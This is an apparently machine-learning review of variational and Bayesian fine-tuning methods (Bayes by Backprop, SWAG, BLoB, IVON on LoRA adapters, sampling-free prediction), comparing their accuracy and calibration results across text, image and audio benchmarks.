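*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned networks on five classification datasets from WILDS, a collection with realistic distribution shifts. Three datasets contained images, of animals photographed by cameras in new locations, satellite views from different years, and cells from new experimental batches. The other two contained text, with online comments to be classified as toxic or not and Amazon reviews by new reviewers. The methods included dropout, SWAG, the Laplace approximation, Bayes by Backprop, an early version of IVON, and ensembles of these. Bayes by Backprop learned distributions only over the weights of the newly added classification layers.

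The text classifiers used DistilBERT, which has about 66 million weights and is small by current standards. The table gives results for all the Amazon test reviews and for the group of comments on which each method was least accurate.

| Method | Amazon accuracy | Amazon ECE | Amazon NLL | Comments accuracy | Comments ECE | Comments NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 6.7% | 0.815 | 42.0% | 35.3% | 1.455 |
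| Deep ensemble | 65.9% | 5.8% | 0.800 | 41.9% | 34.9% | 1.416 |
| SWAG | 63.9% | 3.2% | 0.840 | 44.8% | 19.7% | 0.872 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 69.5% | 15.4% | 0.898 | 53.7% | 36.2% | 2.192 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 70.9% | 10.5% | 0.748 | 52.5% | 33.8% | 1.801 |

Here variational training raised accuracy but made confidence less reliable, the opposite of what Ovadia and colleagues found on MNIST. Seligmann and colleagues tested two explanations for the higher accuracy. Weaker weight decay improved the ordinary network's accuracy on the comments dataset, but Bayes by Backprop was still more accurate. On the Amazon dataset, applying dropout and SWAG only to the last layers did not produce a similar gain.

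Accuracy also rose on reviewers from the training set, from 67.8% to 73.0%, so the gain was not specific to distribution shift. The ordinary network may have been undertrained, since its validation accuracy on Amazon was still rising after three passes through the data and all the methods stopped after five.

Seligmann and colleagues also credit SWAG with the best calibration on text, but this holds only in some comparisons. Dropout had a lower ECE on Amazon (2.0%). Over all the comments, not just the hardest group, SWAG had an ECE of 15.2%, compared with 1.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy was about four points lower. SWAG reduced confidence everywhere, which improved calibration on the group where the other models were most overconfident.

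Bayes by Backprop failed on the cell images, which have 1,139 classes. Its accuracy on new batches was 3.8%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 12.2% for an ensemble. The network has 2.3 million weights between its last 2,048 features and its 1,139 outputs. The animal classifier, with 182 classes, has only 0.37 million weights in that layer, and Bayes by Backprop was slightly more accurate and better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on that task. The KL penalty may explain part of the difference in results between the two tasks, but multiplying it by 0.2 raised accuracy on the cell images only to 4.6%.

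### Ensembles that share a starting point

Ensembles barely improved on single networks in the text experiments. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they reached the same solution. This agrees with *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023), which found that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in the same low-loss region, which limits their diversity. Exploring that region more widely can improve an ensemble, but leaving it makes the ensemble worse because the models lose the benefit of pre-training.

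Separate pre-training runs would give more variety, but providers usually release only one pre-trained version of a large model because pre-training is so expensive (*Ex Uno Pluria*, 2024). *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that, with little fine-tuning data, varying the pre-training produced better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning.

But a shared starting checkpoint cannot be the whole explanation. The image ensembles also started from a single checkpoint, with only the new last layer initialized differently, yet they raised accuracy on the animal photographs from 70.8% to 75.2% and cut ECE from 14.0% to 1.9%. Training took a similar number of updates, 97,000 for the animal photographs and 84,000 for the comments. The learning rate for the animal photographs was three times as high, which may have let the ensemble members move further apart. The architecture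 and task also differed.

### BLoB: Bayes by Backprop on an adapter

BLoB, short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, gives each entry of A its own Gaussian and keeps B free of noise. B starts at exactly zero, so the noise in A has no effect at first and matters only as B grows. If both matrices were noisy, the update BA would be random from the first step. Its average would be zero, but each sampled model would differ from the pre-trained one, and training would fluctuate.

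All the entries in one column of BA depend on the same r random numbers, so the full model's weights become correlated, as in the low-rank networks of Toure and Stephens. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a matching low-rank prior centred on W₀, the KL penalty for the full matrix equals the penalty for A alone, which is easy to compute. They also adapted Flipout to the low-rank noise, reweighted the KL penalty, and made the variances converge faster by setting each standard deviation to the square of a learned number.

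They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on six sets of commonsense questions. The figures below are averages over the six.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 18.1% | 1.53 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.3% | 19.3% | 1.48 |
| Plain Bayes by Backprop on A | 75.6% | 15.2% | 1.06 |
| Laplace approximation | 76.8% | 11.8% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, variational mean | 78.7% | 12.1% | 0.69 |
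| BLoB, ten samples averaged | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 |

BLoB was most accurate when it used only the variational mean. Averaging predictions over weight samples lowered accuracy by 1.1 points but gave a much lower ECE. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the sampled version was better calibrated and almost as accurate. Plain Bayes by Backprop was unreliable, with an average accuracy of 56.5% on the small WinoGrande set, not far above guessing.

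The ensemble was a weak competitor partly because Wang and colleagues averaged its members' logits rather than their probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three members give the first one logits of 6, 6 and −3 relative to the second. Averaging the logits gives 3, or 95% confidence in the first answer, while averaging the probabilities gives 68%. Averaging logits therefore hides much of the disagreement between members that an ensemble is meant to show.

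The main comparison also leaves out temperature scaling. On the small WinoGrande set, BLoB with ten samples had an NLL of 0.63. Giving every answer from the ordinary model 69% confidence, to match its accuracy, would give an NLL of 0.62 and an ECE near zero. So on that dataset, BLoB's probabilities were no better than a crude correction of the ordinary model's.

The BLoB paper also reports a test under distribution shift, in which adapters trained on elementary science questions were tested on college chemistry and physics. BLoB had an NLL of 1.38 on chemistry and 1.46 on physics. The ensemble did better (1.28 and 1.39), and ordinary fine-tuning did worse (1.56 and 1.66). The paper gives two different ECEs for the ensemble on the elementary questions, 15.3% and 13.3%, so small differences between the baselines deserve little weight.

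### IVON on an adapter

IVON is simpler to use because it replaces the optimiser and leaves the adapter unchanged. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* that it improved accuracy by 2.8 points and ECE by 4.6 points over AdamW on Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. In a fuller study, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the newer Llama-3.2-3B on the same six question sets that BLoB used, with five runs per method.

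| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Laplace approximation | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| BLoB, variational mean | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON, variational mean | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

IVON improved on AdamW in all three columns and lost almost no accuracy when it averaged samples. BLoB was better calibrated but less accurate. The ranking therefore depends on whether one compares accuracy or predicted probabilities, and temperature scaling might change the ranking by probabilities.

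The accuracy gain seems to come from less overfitting, since it shrinks with more training data. On WinoGrande, IVON's variational mean beat AdamW by 2.9 points with the small training set and by 0.2 points with the medium one. The corresponding gains for BLoB's mean on Llama2-7B were 1.9 points and zero. On BoolQ, which has much more training data, IVON was 0.7 points less accurate than AdamW.

Part of the improvement comes from pruning. After training, Cong and colleagues set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero, and they call this step essential to IVON's results. Pruning at random did worse, so the learned variances help identify which weights matter. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they used the variational mean without pruning, and the average score rose from 87.6 to 88.1.

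The extra computation was small. Sampling and the IVON update took 1.5 milliseconds per step, while the rest of the step took 167.

Newer methods make different parts of the adapter random. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) applied a method inspired by Gaussian processes to models with 7 to 30 billion weights. They reduced ECE by up to 84% and NLL by up to 76% with competitive accuracy, using about 1.2 times the training compute. Typical reductions are smaller. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch the adapter's r components on and off, which needs only r random quantities per matrix. They report better calibration without a loss of accuracy. *BaRA* (2026) lets the number of components depend on the input, whereas earlier Bayesian adapters generally fix it in advance.

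Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, also applied IVON to reinforcement learning. They trained two 7-billion-weight models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using weight noise to produce more varied attempts. Spreading the attempts at each problem over several sampled networks raised average scores from 43.0% to 44.0% for one model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for the other. The experiment measured problem solving but did not measure calibration.

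### A small test on audio questions

*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) compares IVON with AdamW on multiple-choice questions about recordings. Chen used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that accepts audio and text, on about 8,100 questions and averaged each result over ten runs. In the table, "Mean" is the variational mean, and "8" is the average over eight weight samples.

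| Questions | Accuracy, AdamW | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, 8 | ECE, AdamW | ECE, mean | ECE, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine mammal calls | 88.57% | 89.02% | 88.93% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Order and timing of sounds | 67.39% | 67.16% | 67.16% | 26.2% | 18.6% | 15.6% |
| Complex scenes | 84.21% | 85.02% | 85.02% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 7.9% |

The accuracy differences are tiny. The marine mammal test has only about 200 questions, so IVON's lead there is roughly one question. Calibration improved much more, and the variational mean alone gave most of the gain. On the marine mammal test, the mean accounted for 2.3 of the 3.1 points by which ECE fell. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, by contrast, the whole calibration gain came from averaging.

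Chen also measured the share of questions each model could answer with an error rate of at most 1% if it skipped the ones it was least sure about. For marine mammals, this share was 51.5% with AdamW, 61.8% with the variational mean and 66.8% with eight samples. Like the referral test on retinal scans, this measure depends on how well a model ranks its answers by confidence, so a general reduction in confidence doesn't fully explain the improvement.

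Averaging predictions over four or fewer weight samples could be less accurate than using the mean weights alone. Narrowing the weight distribution at test time raised accuracy slightly but worsened calibration, so the trained model still had a small trade-off between the two.

### One pass instead of many samples

In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to average samples by replacing the repeated runs with one pass that carries a mean and a variance for every activation. Suppose a weight has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, and its input has mean 2 and variance 0.1. If the two are independent, their product has mean 1 and variance (0.01 + 0.25) × 0.1 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.066. A layer adds up these means and variances over its inputs.

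Nonlinear units need more care because the variance of a unit's input changes its average output, as in the earlier example of noisy border pixels. The method uses exact formulas for these units and a new approximation for normalisation layers. It samples only the logits at the end, which takes very little computation.

It treats activations as independent, which they are not, and the resulting errors build up with depth. Wieczorek and colleagues correct for this by scaling the variances at selected layers, using factors fitted on held-out data much like the T of temperature scaling. The table shows results for ViT-Base, a pre-trained image transformer that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with IVON. The last column gives the share of images that the model can label with an error rate of at most 0.5%.

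| Prediction | Relative time | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational mean | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.49 | 4.6% | 39.2% |
| Mean with temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.47 | 2.8% | 37.4% |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 87.0% | 0.49 | 2.7% | 43.4% |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 87.5% | 0.46 | 2.0% | 44.9% |
| One calibrated pass | 2.6 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 1.9% | 45.1% |

Two samples doubled the computation and gave slightly lower accuracy than the mean, with about the same ECE as temperature scaling. Four samples were better on every score. The single calibrated pass was better than four samples and took less time. On the ImageNet network that Shen and colleagues had trained with IVON, it used 2.9 times the computation of one sample and reached 77.5% accuracy, about what they got by averaging 64 samples.

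The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the sampled predictions were not calibrated on held-out data. Even so, sampling still did better on some tasks. For ViLT, which answers questions about images, four samples gave an ECE of 2.1%, compared with 3.7% for the calibrated pass. The new method roughly doubles the memory needed for a prediction, and Wieczorek and colleagues tested it only with IVON and not on text generation.

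### What short fine-tuning runs leave untested

A fine-tuned model gets most of its accuracy from ordinary pre-training. The audio model already averaged 53.8% across the three question sets without fine-tuning. A variational optimiser therefore starts from a working network, and its success at fine-tuning does not show that it could have trained that network from scratch.

Seligmann and colleagues tested both situations. When they trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from random weights, Bayes by Backprop was 89.8% accurate and ordinary training 92.5%. Bayes by Backprop also had a worse NLL (0.387 against 0.296) and about the same ECE, even though they had multiplied the KL penalty by 0.2. On Amazon reviews, the same method gained four points of accuracy. The two experiments also differed in task, architecture and number of noisy layers, so the starting point may not be the only reason for the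 different results.

Short runs are also a weak test of the variational objective, because its KL penalty hardly affects them. In the audio study, Chen set IVON's N to 10 million for about 8,100 examples, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by 0.0008. Weight decay was zero, so there was no proper prior to pull the means back. The initial settings gave every adapter weight a standard deviation of 0.01. At IVON's usual averaging rate, 94% of the starting curvature estimate would remain after roughly 6,100 training steps, compared with 14% in Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. Chen's settings would therefore largely determine the amount of noise. To test the objective, a fine-tuning run would need the full KL penalty and enough steps for the variances to settle.
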